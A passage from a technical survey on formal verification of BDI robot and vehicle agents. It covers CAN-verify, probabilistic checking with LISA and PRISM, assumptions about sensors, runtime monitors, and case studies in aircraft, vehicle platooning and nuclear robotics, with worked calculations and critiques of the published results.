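They could not check whether the two-intention version succeeds, because CAN deletes an intention in the same way whether it has succeeded or failed, and intentions have no names. The checker can look for a failure mark just before the deletion when there is a single intention, but with two there is no way to tell which one was deleted. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by giving each task a name and a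 status: pending, active, success or failure. Their version of the retrieval aircraft had 44 states and satisfied all the properties they checked, including that a completed task ends with the status "success".

Building the model also exposed a disagreement between published definitions of CAN. In one, an agent drops a blocked plan at once and looks for an alternative later, while in the other it drops the plan only if an alternative can start immediately. If the agent's beliefs change before it looks for an alternative, the two definitions may lead it to choose different plans. Archibald and colleagues do not say which definition is better, but their rules let a modeller swap them and compare the results.

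### CAN-verify and a fault in the order of steps

*CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, turns this method into a tool for programmers who do not know formal logic. The tool first looks for simple mistakes, such as a plan that uses an undefined action. It then translates the program into bigraphs, generates the states and checks them with PRISM. By default, it tests whether each task succeeds on all runs or some, and whether it fails on all or some.

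The dust and photo program passed the check for simple mistakes, but PRISM found that it does not always succeed. The aircraft carries out two plans side by side:

- Dust: collect a sample, analyse it, send back the results.
- Photo: focus the camera, save the shots, compress them.

Saving the shots fills the storage, and compressing them frees it. Sending back the dust results requires free storage, so it fails if the agent does it between saving and compressing the shots. Once the agent has selected both plans, it can interleave the six actions in 20 ways, and 6 of these contain the fault. The agent can also fail earlier, if it collects dust before selecting the photo plan. Collecting dust uses up memory that the plan's guard requires to be free, so the plan no longer applies. Xu and colleagues repaired the program by making the agent finish the dust task before starting on the photos,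 and used the tool to confirm that the program then always succeeds.

Users can add requirements in English, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_work holds". The tool matches the exact wording and lets the user fill in only the beliefs (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025, *CAN-Verify*). To show that something never happens, a user can ask whether it eventually happens in some execution, and a "no" means that it never does. A requirement such as "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually charges" does not fit the pattern, so the user has to write it in temporal logic.

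The tool can repeat a check for several initial belief bases. In one example, a commuter can drive, take the bus or walk, depending on whether a car is available and whether the bus drivers are on strike, and a single command checks all three situations.

Size is still a problem. When Xu and colleagues programmed a robot to clean and inspect every floor of a building, the time to generate the states grew exponentially with the number of floors, from a few seconds to a couple of hours. They consider this acceptable for a tool that programmers use before deployment.

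A check of the CAN rules covers every applicable plan the agent might choose, whereas Gwendolen by default takes the first in the list. A positive result therefore doesn't depend on the order the programmer wrote the plans in. But CAN-verify only records the expected effects of actions and cannot carry them out, so a robot needs other software to run the program, and that software may not follow the CAN rules.

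The encoding also assumes that the world changes only when the agent changes it. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues instead model environments that can change unpredictably.

### Calculating the chance of success

If an agent's actions can fail, the claim that its mission always succeeds is usually false, so it is more useful to know how likely the mission is to succeed. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM calculate this from a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition between them.

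LISA, the simplified relative of Jason, makes such a chain easy to derive because its agents never choose between events or intentions. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, describe an agent's state by its current beliefs, the latest changes in those beliefs, and the step reached in each plan.

The programmer writes the agent in a restricted form of English and adds probabilities for percepts and for the results of actions. In the example by Izzo and colleagues, a boat searches an area for mines and asks its operators for instructions when the sea is too rough. The annotation `continue[0.6,5,0]` means that the operators tell the boat to continue with probability 0.6, after an average of five reasoning cycles with zero variance. The entry for "abort" has probability 0.4.

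A script translates the program into PRISM's input language within tens of milliseconds, creating one variable for each belief and one for each plan. The model alternates between updating the beliefs at random, according to the stated probabilities, and advancing each plan if the beliefs allow it.

If every plan has a different triggering condition, the agent never has to choose between plans and the model is a Markov chain. Otherwise, the model is a Markov decision process, which also contains choices without probabilities. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities across all ways of making those choices. For example, if a rough sea could trigger either of two plans, with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the minimum probability of success would be 0.6 and the maximum 0.7.

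Izzo and colleagues modelled the boat both ways, with ten plans and three logic rules. They asked for the minimum probability that it completes its mission within 100 steps.

| Model | States | Time to build | Time to check | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.6389 |
| Markov decision process | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.9 s | 0.6357 |

In the decision process, the boat can go back for missed spots immediately or at the end of the mission. The closeness of the two probabilities does not prove that this choice has little effect, because the Markov chain version has extra conditions in its program. Finding how far the choice can change the result would also require the maximum probability for the decision process.

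PRISM can also calculate the chance of a conflict between plans. For example, if one plan contains "go left" and another "go right", a user can ask for the maximum probability that the agent ever performs both at the same time.

### One probability worked out by hand

The 2016 paper on LISA by Izzo and colleagues has an example that, with a few simplifications, is small enough to calculate by hand. A boat with 15 units of fuel has to explore two areas. Reaching the first area, exploring a block, crossing to the second area and returning to base each use one unit. If each area has five blocks and the boat finishes one area before moving to the other, the mission takes 1 + 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 13 units in good weather.

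Exploring a block in bad weather uses two units instead of one, so the boat has enough for two such blocks. Each block has bad weather with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

| Blocks in bad weather | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 |
| 1 | 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387 |
| 2 | 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.194 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.930 |

The mission succeeds with probability 93%. If the property required the boat only to explore both areas, and not to return, the boat could tolerate a third block in bad weather and the probability would be 98.7%. Carelessly choosing this weaker property would therefore hide most of the failures.

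The assumption of independence matters too, because bad weather tends to last. If the weather at the start lasted for the whole mission, the boat would succeed whenever that weather was good, which is 90% of the time. The difference is small here, but it would be larger in a stormier region. With a 30% chance of bad weather, the boat succeeds 38% of the time if the blocks are independent and 70% of the time if the weather never changes. LISA lets the programmer make one percept depend on others, but the programmer has to know about the dependence.

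### Choosing plans by probability

Once PRISM has built a model, it can run further queries on that model in seconds. LISA's designers therefore propose that the agent use PRISM during the mission to choose between plans. The agent would start the model from its current beliefs, calculate each plan's probability of success and take the best one.

Izzo and colleagues also describe a shortcut. PRISM can list the runs that reach the goal from most to least probable, and the agent takes the first action of the most probable run. This can select a plan that is less likely to succeed. Suppose one plan can succeed in a single way, with probability 0.4, and another in three ways, each with probability 0.3. The most probable run belongs to the first plan, although the second succeeds 90% of the time. Comparing each plan's total probability of success avoids this mistake.

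CAN has similar extensions. *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, adds probabilities so that a checker can calculate how likely the agent is to complete an intention. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, also by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, instead leaves the agent's choices open and computes the strategy that makes success most likely. Such a strategy could determine which plan the conference traveller tries first. If the car trip works with probability 0.7 and the flight with 0.9, independently, the order makes no difference, and the traveller arrives with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97. But if a breakdown on the road made the traveller miss the flight, starting with the car would reduce this to 0.7. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) also allows for uncertain beliefs,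 such as those from noisy sensors.

### How the methods compare

| | Proof in Isabelle | Bigraphs and CAN-verify | LISA and PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is checked | A description of the agent's actions | The program under the rules of CAN | A probabilistic model generated from the program |
| What the user supplies | Action descriptions, the property and the proof | The program and, if desired, extra properties | The program, probabilities and a query |
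| Automation | Partial, though AI systems can now write long proofs | Full, for the supported properties | Full, once the probabilities are known |
| Published examples | One agent with five actions | Up to 856 states in the aircraft examples | 270,268 states |
| What limits size | The number of actions and the difficulty of each proof | The number of states and the size of each graph | The number and structure of the states |
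| Answer | A proof, or no result | Yes or no for each property | A probability, or a minimum and maximum |

The state counts are not directly comparable, since bigraph models include intermediate steps, but the difference in speed is large. PRISM built the LISA models at 4,000 to 7,000 states a second, while BigraphER generated between 8 and 57, and Agent Java PathFinder about three in its cruise control checks. PRISM stores many states together in a compact diagram instead of generating them one at a time. LISA also has a simpler language, which treats goals as beliefs.

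A failed proof attempt is hard to interpret. The property may be false, a description may lack a frame axiom, or the person or AI system may have missed an existing proof. A model checker that finishes its search shows whether the property holds in the model, so it is sensible to run one on a small version of the agent before attempting a proof for the full version.

None of the three methods examines the software that runs on the robot, so a mistake in translating it can hide a fault. Suppose a translator confused the two kinds of negation and turned the guard "does not believe that waypoint 4 is hot" into "believes that waypoint 4 is not hot". The model would pass the check because it would stay away from the waypoint whenever its detector lost power, but the robot would drive in under the same conditions.

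## From what the agent believes to what is true

A model checker can establish that a robot never drives to a waypoint it believes is hot. The people responsible for the robot also want to know whether it will drive to a waypoint that really is hot. To answer that, they need assumptions about its sensors, its motors and its surroundings.

### Numbers below, symbols above

Systems controlled by a BDI agent usually have several layers. Feedback controllers at the bottom measure how far a quantity is from its intended value and adjust the machinery. *Autonomous Systems Architectures*, a chapter of Dennis and Fisher's book, explains that these controllers take in numbers and produce numbers, and that similar inputs often lead to similar outputs. They are suitable for holding a satellite on course, but less suitable for switching from one fuel line to another. The agent at the top makes such decisions,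 using statements that are either true or false.

An abstraction layer translates between the agent and the physical system. In the satellites of *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, the layer receives the fuel pressure of each thruster. When the pressure drops below 1, it adds `broken(x)` to a set of beliefs that it shares with the agent. The agent then requests a change of fuel line, and the layer turns this request into four valve settings. After a wait, the layer deletes `broken(x)` without measuring the pressure again, so the agent believes the thruster is fixed. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores `broken(x)`.

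The researchers model checked only the agent. Quantities such as pressure vary continuously, so model checking the whole system would require calculating the range of values each one can reach in each state. Those ranges depend on earlier states, which makes it hard to check one part separately. The calculation also scales poorly when the decisions are complex. Mathematical analysis and physical tests suit the lower layers better.

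The agent's possible inputs, by contrast, form a finite list. Anyone can compile it by searching the abstraction layer's code for every shared belief it adds or deletes. In the simplest environment model, the agent can receive any combination of these beliefs. Some combinations, such as a driver pressing both pedals, may never occur in practice, although a faulty sensor could report them. A property that holds for every combination needs no assumption about which reports are plausible. However, the researchers did assume that percepts change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time, so the check could miss a fault caused by a percept that changes while the agent is reasoning.

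### Two different claims about belief

The traditional safety requirement is □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". The researchers replace it with □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". They also explain this formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that is a different claim, □¬B bad. An agent with no information about whether something bad is happening can satisfy □¬B bad but not □B¬bad.

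| What the agent believes | ¬B bad | B¬bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | holds | fails |
| That nothing bad is happening | holds | holds |
| That something bad is happening | fails | fails |

An agent whose belief base is always empty, perhaps because its sensors have failed, satisfies □¬B bad trivially.

Each claim also needs its own assumption to show that nothing bad is happening. With □¬B bad, we must assume that the agent notices every danger, and with □B¬bad, that it never wrongly believes that all is well.

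Agent Java PathFinder's property language cannot express B¬bad, so the programmer has to give the agent a positive belief instead, such as "safe". The same study does this for a cruise control agent with the property □(A accelerate → B safe), which means that the car accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

The value of that result depends on how the software calculates "safe". Suppose the car behind accelerates at rate *A* for its reaction time ε and then brakes at rate *b*, while the car in front brakes at rate *B*. To avoid a collision, it needs

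gap > v_f²/2*b* − v_l²/2*B* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + εv_f)

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the cars behind and in front. If both drive at 30 metres per second and brake at 5 m/s², *A* is 2 m/s² and ε is one second, the gap must exceed 1.4 × 31 = 43.4 metres. The paper prints the formula without the term εv_f, the distance the car covers at its current speed before it reacts. That version gives 1.4 metres. This is probably just a misprint, but model checking the agent would not reveal the same mistake in the software, because the car would still accelerate only when it believed "safe".

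More recent work still states requirements in terms of belief. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives as an example the property that a robot will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". It suggests translating such properties into natural language so that people without formal training can check them against the requirements. The translation would have to keep the word "believe", since a robot with a wrong position estimate could satisfy the property while in the wrong room.

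### Proving that the robot finds the human

The rescue robot described earlier shows how to get from beliefs to facts. The model checker supplied a percept at random, human or no human, each time the agent asked. On a grid of nine squares, it established this property:

- **Search:** □¬B human → (◇B at(1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(9)). If the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it is in square 1, and likewise for every other square.

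The researchers then added three assumptions about the world:

- **Sensors:** At every moment, the robot believes it sees the human if and only if they are in the same square.
- **Motors:** At every moment, the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is there.
- **Stationary human:** The human stays in one square, *h*, throughout.

The conclusion is that the robot finds the human, which means at some point they are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. The proof starts by assuming the robot never believes it sees a human.

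| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The robot eventually believes it is in *h* | Search |
| 2. At that moment it really is in *h* | Motors |
| 3. The human is in *h* at that moment too | Stationary human |
| 4. The robot therefore believes it sees the human | Sensors |

Step 4 contradicts the supposition, so the robot must at some point believe it sees the human. The sensor assumption implies that the robot and the human are then in the same square. An automatic prover confirmed the argument for the nine squares.

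The paper also writes out the search property in full, but that version mistakenly applies □ to the whole "if … then" formula. This would require a robot that finds the human in the first square to visit the other eight as well. The formula given to the prover is bracketed correctly.

If the human moves, step 3 fails. Suppose the robot searches square 1 while the human is in square 2, and the two then swap places. The robot visits both squares, its sensors and motors work perfectly, and it still concludes that the area is empty.

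The other two assumptions are also stricter than they look. The theorem is valid, but a robot that runs this program does not meet its conditions. The program records the robot's new position before the robot drives there, so the robot believes it is in the new square while still on its way. The motor assumption is therefore false whenever the robot has to travel. The sensor assumption requires the belief to appear at the instant the robot reaches the human, but Gwendolen can take a cycle to turn a report into a belief.

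Two weaker assumptions would be enough: the robot has no false alarms, and whenever it believes it is in the human's square, it gets there and believes it sees the human before moving on. These are more realistic, but they depend on the agent's reasoning as well as on the hardware. The second fails, for example, if the agent selects its oldest intention first and leaves the report of the human waiting in the queue.

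### Combining the results for two robots

When the searching robot finds someone, it calls a second robot to lift the rubble. Checking each robot separately avoids the growth in the number of joint states. The results can then be combined logically through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component is checked under assumptions about the others.

| Link in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
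| If the searcher believes it has found a human, it eventually sends a message | Model checked |
| If the searcher sends a message, the lifter eventually receives it | Assumed |
| If the lifter receives the message, it eventually believes the human is free | Model checked |

It follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free.

The researchers also considered a lifter that keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the human is clear. Nobody can verify that this lifter will ever believe the human is free, because the report may never come. The model checker could show only that the lifter eventually intends to free the human or believes it has done so. To prove more, the researchers assumed that whenever the lifter has this intention, it eventually believes the rubble is clear, an assumption that covers most of the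 physical work of the rescue.

### Checking satellites that had already passed tests

The satellite study applied this approach to a program that the researchers had not originally written with verification in mind. A satellite in low Earth orbit is visible to a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle many faults alone. Each satellite had to move into position in a formation, using thrusters along three axes with two fuel lines each. The researchers had already tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures, and in a test facility, on physical satellites that they could push off course.

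For model checking, they assumed that the software supplies a route when asked, and that a satellite that follows the route eventually believes it is in position. The second column below gives the number of percept combinations if each percept can be present or absent independently.

| Thrusters that can fail | Combinations | What the satellite eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
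| None | 4 | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| x | 16 | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| x, y and z | 256 | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 78 min 42 s |

The last check took by far the longest but established less than the one before it, since a satellite that noticed a broken thruster and did nothing about it would pass. The researchers wanted to show that the satellite recovers from a failure of any thruster, but the automaton for that property was too large to build in a reasonable time.

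Even the result for thruster x needed the further assumptions that changing the fuel line eventually fixes the thruster and that a broken thruster never leads the agent to abort. But the agent itself decides to abort when a thruster fails and has no spare line left, so the second assumption excludes the cases in which both lines fail.

The checks nevertheless found faults that the tests had missed. The agent had no suitable plan for a thruster that broke after it had aborted, or for one that broke again after a successful repair. The researchers added plans for these cases. *Verifying autonomous systems* reports another fault, in which a satellite that was ordered to move elsewhere while dealing with a broken fuel line could try to go to two places at once.

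The checks had to leave out many inputs. In this program a position can take eight values, and each of the three thrusters has two lines. Allowing all of these would give 25 percepts and about 34 million combinations each time the agent acts. The checks in the table allowed only the middle position in a line and no messages from other satellites. Further checks covered a leader that coordinates four satellites, and the slowest, in which the formation changes, took 65 minutes. These further checks did not include thruster failures, unknown senders or corrupted messages. The paper lists the inputs for each check, so readers can see which cases were not verified, such as a thruster failing while the formation is changing.

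### Writing assumptions down and monitoring them

Assumptions about percepts can make a check much faster, but the result then depends on those assumptions. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues designed a small language with three kinds of rule for writing them down, in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021).

| Rule | Example | What it requires |
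|---|---|---|
| When | When the car believes the driver is accelerating, it believes it is safe | The first belief can hold only while the second does |
| Before | The car believes the driver is accelerating before it believes it is at the speed limit | The first belief must have appeared at some earlier time |
| Cause | Opening the mast causes the rover to believe the mast is open | The belief must be the next relevant event after the action |

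A compiler turns the rules into a description of the permitted sequences of beliefs and actions. The software uses this description to generate both an environment model for Agent Java PathFinder and a monitor that runs alongside the agent. The monitor can therefore check the assumptions that the verification relied on.

For a cruise control agent with four percepts, the "when" rule in the table reduces the 16 combinations to 12. With the "before" rule as well, the check took 2,947 states and four and a half minutes, compared with 7,378 states and twelve minutes without rules. Rules made a bigger difference in checking a simulated Mars rover. Without rules, the model checker ran out of memory, and with nine rules it finished in 51 seconds after 10,438 states.

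Some of the reduction in verification work for the car came from a questionable assumption. Ferrando and colleagues justify the "before" rule by saying that a car must accelerate to reach the speed limit. However, the rule covers only acceleration by the driver, and this agent is meant to reach the speed limit by itself. The check therefore left out every journey on which the agent reaches the limit before the driver has touched the accelerator. The monitor would report a violation the first time this happened on the road.

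The monitor receives an event whenever the abstraction layer adds or deletes a belief and whenever the agent acts. Monitoring took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.7 milliseconds for the rover, and it hardly affected memory use. Ferrando and colleagues demonstrated the monitor with two violations.

In the first, they changed the cruise control program so that it no longer overrode the driver. The car could now fail to brake if the driver kept accelerating when it was unsafe, but the program still passed the check because the "when" rule excludes unsafe acceleration. When they accelerated in unsafe conditions in the simulator, the monitor immediately reported a violation, but the car could still crash. A driver can also easily break the rule by accident. If another vehicle cuts in while the driver is accelerating, "safe" no longer holds and the assumption fails.

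In the second, they made the rover's mast fail to open. The monitor required the belief "mast open" to follow the command to open it, but the belief never came. The monitor reported the violation only when the agent issued its next command, to turn the wheels. If the agent had waited for the mast, the monitor would have raised no alarm.

Assumptions that contain "eventually" are even harder to monitor. The satellite study assumed that a satellite following a route eventually believes it is in position. A monitor, like a finite test, can never refute such a claim, so engineers would have to add a deadline.

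The monitor also depends on the agent's sensors. If a scanner misses an obstacle, the abstraction layer reports nothing, and the monitor has nothing to check. Ferrando and Malvone point out in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) that traditional runtime verification assumes the monitor perceives everything accurately. They propose a monitor that can reason about incomplete information and demonstrate it on robotic systems.

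### What to do after a violation

Once an assumption fails, the verified property may still hold, but the verification is no longer evidence that it does. During testing, developers can correct the assumption and run the model checker again. If the system is already in operation, Ferrando and colleagues suggest bringing in a person or a failsafe system.

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a robot that checks its assumptions at every time step. If one fails, the software automatically relaxes it enough to allow what has just happened, repairs the task if possible, and lets the robot resume from its current state. It can do this because it generates the robot's controller from a logical specification and can generate another when the assumptions change. A BDI agent's plans usually come from a programmer, who would have to revise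 them and verify the agent again.

### Does the guarantee cover only the easy part?

One could object that this approach verifies only the easy part of the system and assumes that the hard part works. For the people involved, it matters more that a detector notices someone under rubble, or that "safe" is calculated correctly, than that a handful of plans fit together. *Verifying autonomous systems* explicitly leaves the accuracy of the agent's beliefs to other methods.

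The satellite study is evidence that the decisions are not so easy to get right. The faults it found had gone undetected in both simulation and physical tests, and they arose from ordinary events in an unexpected order. But the objection is right that the verification depends heavily on its assumptions. If the rescue robot's detector has an independent 98% chance of being correct in each square, the assumption that it is always correct holds for 83% of searches of nine squares and only 13% of searches of a hundred. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* proposes building such probabilities into the theorems, but leaves this to future work.

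The researchers defend their method mainly on the grounds that it makes the assumptions explicit. A detailed simulation of the world also contains assumptions, but they are buried in its code, where even its programmers may overlook them. The rescue proof explicitly assumes that the human does not move. This is an advantage, because anyone who reads the cruise control agent's rules can see that one of them excludes normal driving. But that rule still appeared in the published experiment, so writing an assumption down does not ensure that anyone questions it.

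They also argue that verifying the agent is an improvement on trusting the human operator it often replaces. This is convincing as long as the operator would have acted on the same information, but operators also judge whether to trust their instruments. A person who saw the fuel pressure drop to zero while the thruster kept working normally might suspect the gauge, whereas the satellite agent receives only `broken(x)` and switches fuel lines.

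## Use in aircraft, road vehicles and nuclear sites, and the path to certification

Aviation and road traffic have written rules for how people must behave, and nuclear sites have safety requirements for their equipment. Researchers have translated some of these into temporal logic and checked agents against them.

### An aircraft agent and the Rules of the Air

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe a Gwendolen agent, the Executive, that directs an unmanned aircraft in a flight simulator. The agent takes the aircraft through eleven flight phases, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing in at the destination, while a flight control system does the steering. It queries seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel gauge, the air traffic control link and the sensor that detects other aircraft.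 The subsystems report only when queried, which limits the information reaching the agent and keeps the state space smaller.

The researchers checked 23 properties with Agent Java PathFinder. Some came from the UK's Rules of the Air and others from interviews about airmanship, the things a competent pilot does without a written rule. They did not attempt the whole rulebook, which has some 15,000 words. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes formalising all of it as impractical. Some passages also allow several readings. Four of the translations show how much can change when English is translated into logic.

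| Requirement | Property checked |
|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right | □(B intruder → ◇ B emergency_avoid) |
| No taxiing without permission | □(B taxiing → B taxi_clearance) |
| Pay attention to air traffic control | □◇ B polled(atc) |
| Keep trying to complete the mission until it is complete | ◇(B complete R G complete_mission) |

The first property does not mention turning right. The route planner chooses the turn, so an aircraft with a faulty planner could turn left and still satisfy the formula. The third property requires the agent to query the air traffic control link repeatedly, but an agent that ignored every reply would still satisfy it. The last property requires the Executive to be blindly committed, in Rao and Georgeff's sense. Webster and colleagues concede that it might be better to let the agent give up an impossible mission. They state the assumptions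 behind each translation, so a reader can see what the planner and the sensors must do correctly.

Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of other aircraft. An environment model that only lists possible percepts contains no distances, so the researchers built a model that includes positions, speeds and headings. In it, an intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude and does not react. The model checker tried sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the aircraft never came within 500 feet of the intruder.

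A comparison with the flight simulator showed that the model overestimated the separation between aircraft. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the smallest separation was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the rule still held for every sensor range. The remaining error of 109 feet probably does not matter here, because at the shortest range simple geometry gives a separation of about 745 feet in the model, or 635 feet after subtracting the error.

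This result covers only one type of encounter. Webster and colleagues warn that a more detailed environment model can make a check less general, because the model may leave out situations that a plain list of percepts would include. They suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

The model checker also found a fault that the simulated flights had missed. The Executive received three fuel reports per mission but deleted only two of them, so it could hold two conflicting beliefs about the fuel level and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. In the simulator the aircraft always carried enough fuel, so the mistake had no effect. The checker found the violation in under six minutes. After the researchers added the missing deletion, it took two hours to confirm the repair, although the search covered only 365 states.

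*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes an agent that helps a pilot deal with faulty sensors. The agent uses Soar, a rule-based cognitive architecture, and the researchers translated it for the model checker nuXmv. They verified that the agent does not switch sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees, though they admit that the formula does not perfectly match the original requirement. Without assumptions about the aircraft, the checker produced counterexamples such as an altitude of zero at full throttle, or a sensor fault that disappeared before the agent could diagnose it. Excluding the first is reasonable, but real sensors fail intermittently, so excluding the second could hide a real problem.

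### Road vehicles in a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) gave each following vehicle a Gwendolen agent that decides when to join and leave the platoon, while ordinary controllers handle speed and steering.

To join in the middle of the platoon, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and then agrees to the request. The joining driver changes lane by hand. The agent then switches on automatic speed control, brings the vehicle to within 20 metres of the one in front, and switches on automatic steering. Finally, the gap closes to about 5 metres.

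Some requirements concern the agent's reasons. For example, it must not start the lane change before it believes the leader has agreed. Others concern time, which Agent Java PathFinder cannot handle. The model checker Uppaal can, because it works on timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, but it cannot run an agent program. Kamali and colleagues therefore split the work:

- Agent Java PathFinder checked the program of an individual agent in an environment without clocks, where "receives a reply within three seconds" becomes "eventually receives a reply". This environment allows everything the timed one allows and more, so a property that holds in it also holds in the timed one.
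- Uppaal checked the timing of a platoon with a leader and three followers. A small automaton that contained only the messages and commands replaced each agent.

They proved that the two results can be combined, provided that the agents' reasoning takes no time and that no requirement sets a deadline for a belief. They built the automata by hand, then described the automata's behaviour in temporal logic and checked the agent program against those formulas.

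The agent check took around 12 hours, and the Uppaal checks took less than three seconds. In one Uppaal result, joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, but the durations the paper gives for the separate steps add up to only 30 to 70 seconds. Either the model contains delays the paper does not describe, or one of the figures is wrong.

For brevity, the paper gives most of the agent properties in a weakened form, such as "if the agent never believes the leader has agreed, it never starts the lane change". An agent that changed lane immediately and received the agreement ten seconds later would satisfy this property, even though it broke the rule. The paper also gives a stronger version of this property, which forbids the lane change until the agreement has arrived.

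A more serious gap is that the verified agent has no plans for delayed or lost messages, which are among the cases where its decisions matter most. It should keep the platoon safe during a short delay and dissolve it after a long one. But Agent Java PathFinder could not verify any property when the program included these two procedures, so Kamali and colleagues left them out.

The same agent code ran in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and the researchers tested the system on small outdoor rovers. They were still transferring it to a real road vehicle. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), Kamali, Linker and Fisher added reasoning about space. Each vehicle has a reservation, which is the stretch of road it needs to operate safely, and can claim space in another lane. If the vehicle decides that changing lanes is safe, the claim becomes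 a reservation.

### Rules at junctions

*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) uses Gwendolen and Agent Java PathFinder for the agent controlling a single road vehicle. Junction rules suit this approach because they specify when a driver may go. For example, "give way to traffic from the right" could become the requirement that the agent enters the junction only if it believes nothing is coming from the right.

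A car that never moves satisfies this requirement, so the programmer also has to require that a waiting car eventually enters. This second requirement holds only if the environment model guarantees gaps in the traffic. Checking one car at a time can also miss a deadlock. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each obeys the rule to give way to the right, none of them moves. Only a check that includes all four agents would reveal this.

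### A safety function for a nuclear robot

Benjumea and colleagues present the Scout Mini's agent as a "safety instrumented function", an industrial term for a device that detects a hazard and takes a specific action to prevent or limit harm. Such a function should be independent of the system it supervises, so that one fault cannot disable both. In the prototype, the agent and the navigation software are separate programs written in different languages, but they share a computer and a laser scanner, so a scanner failure would leave both unable to detect the obstacle.

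The researchers wrote the stopping requirement in FRET, a tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. FRET can express deadlines, but the limits of Agent Java PathFinder forced them to weaken "immediately" to "eventually". This is a big concession because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers the five-centimetre safety distance in a tenth of a second.

The relay program, as the paper describes it, differs from the Dafny version that the researchers verified in how it lets the robot start moving again. The described relay passes on velocity commands again once no new stop orders arrive. The Dafny version does so only after receiving a message that cancels the stop, which the printed agent code never sends. If the agent crashed just after stopping the robot, the described relay would let the robot drive on unsupervised, while the Dafny version would keep it still.

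Benjumea and colleagues do not report how many laboratory trials they ran, so a failure rate cannot be estimated from the robot's perfect record there. They acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the same job, but they chose an agent because they want to add responses that a cut-off cannot provide, such as driving the robot back to a door.

### Explaining decisions to operators and inspectors

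People who work with such a robot may also want to know why it did something. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) proposes combining a BDI agent with an "Explainer", a program that receives all the information in the system and records which events triggered which plans.

In its main example, a rover driving from waypoint A to waypoint B in a nuclear waste store detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When an operator asks why, the Explainer can assemble the answer from the agent's own data.

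| Part of the answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The rover was going to B to measure radiation | The goal and the current plan |
| It detected an obstacle between A and B | A belief, and the sensor data behind it |
| It must not collide with obstacles | The rule that made the agent abandon the plan |
| It therefore went to C | The plan that the new belief triggered |

An answer like this reports what the agent believed. If the obstacle was only a reflection, the explanation accurately reports a false belief. The paper suggests attaching an image of the obstacle so that the operator can check.

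The design also covers questions about what the robot will refuse to do. If a nuclear inspector asks why the rover cannot go to a waypoint that is too close to a storage drum, the Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and reports what prevented the move. Most agents would need a modified reasoning cycle to do this. The test is convenient but covers only the agent's current beliefs. The rover might later accept the same instruction if its position estimate drifted. A model checker, by contrast, can examine every set of beliefs that the environment model allows.

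The system had not been built when the paper was written, and the paper reports no user tests of its own. It cites two earlier studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal. The larger study suggests that those explanations may have done better because they were longer and more detailed. In another study, 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics described what they would want to know in various scenarios. Their answers are useful for design, but they do not show that explanations help operators notice a robot's mistakes.

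### Choosing the least bad plan

Society expects a pilot to break the Rules of the Air if necessary to save lives. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended Gwendolen into a language called Ethan to let an unmanned aircraft make such exceptions. An Ethan agent ranks plans by the ethical principles they might violate.

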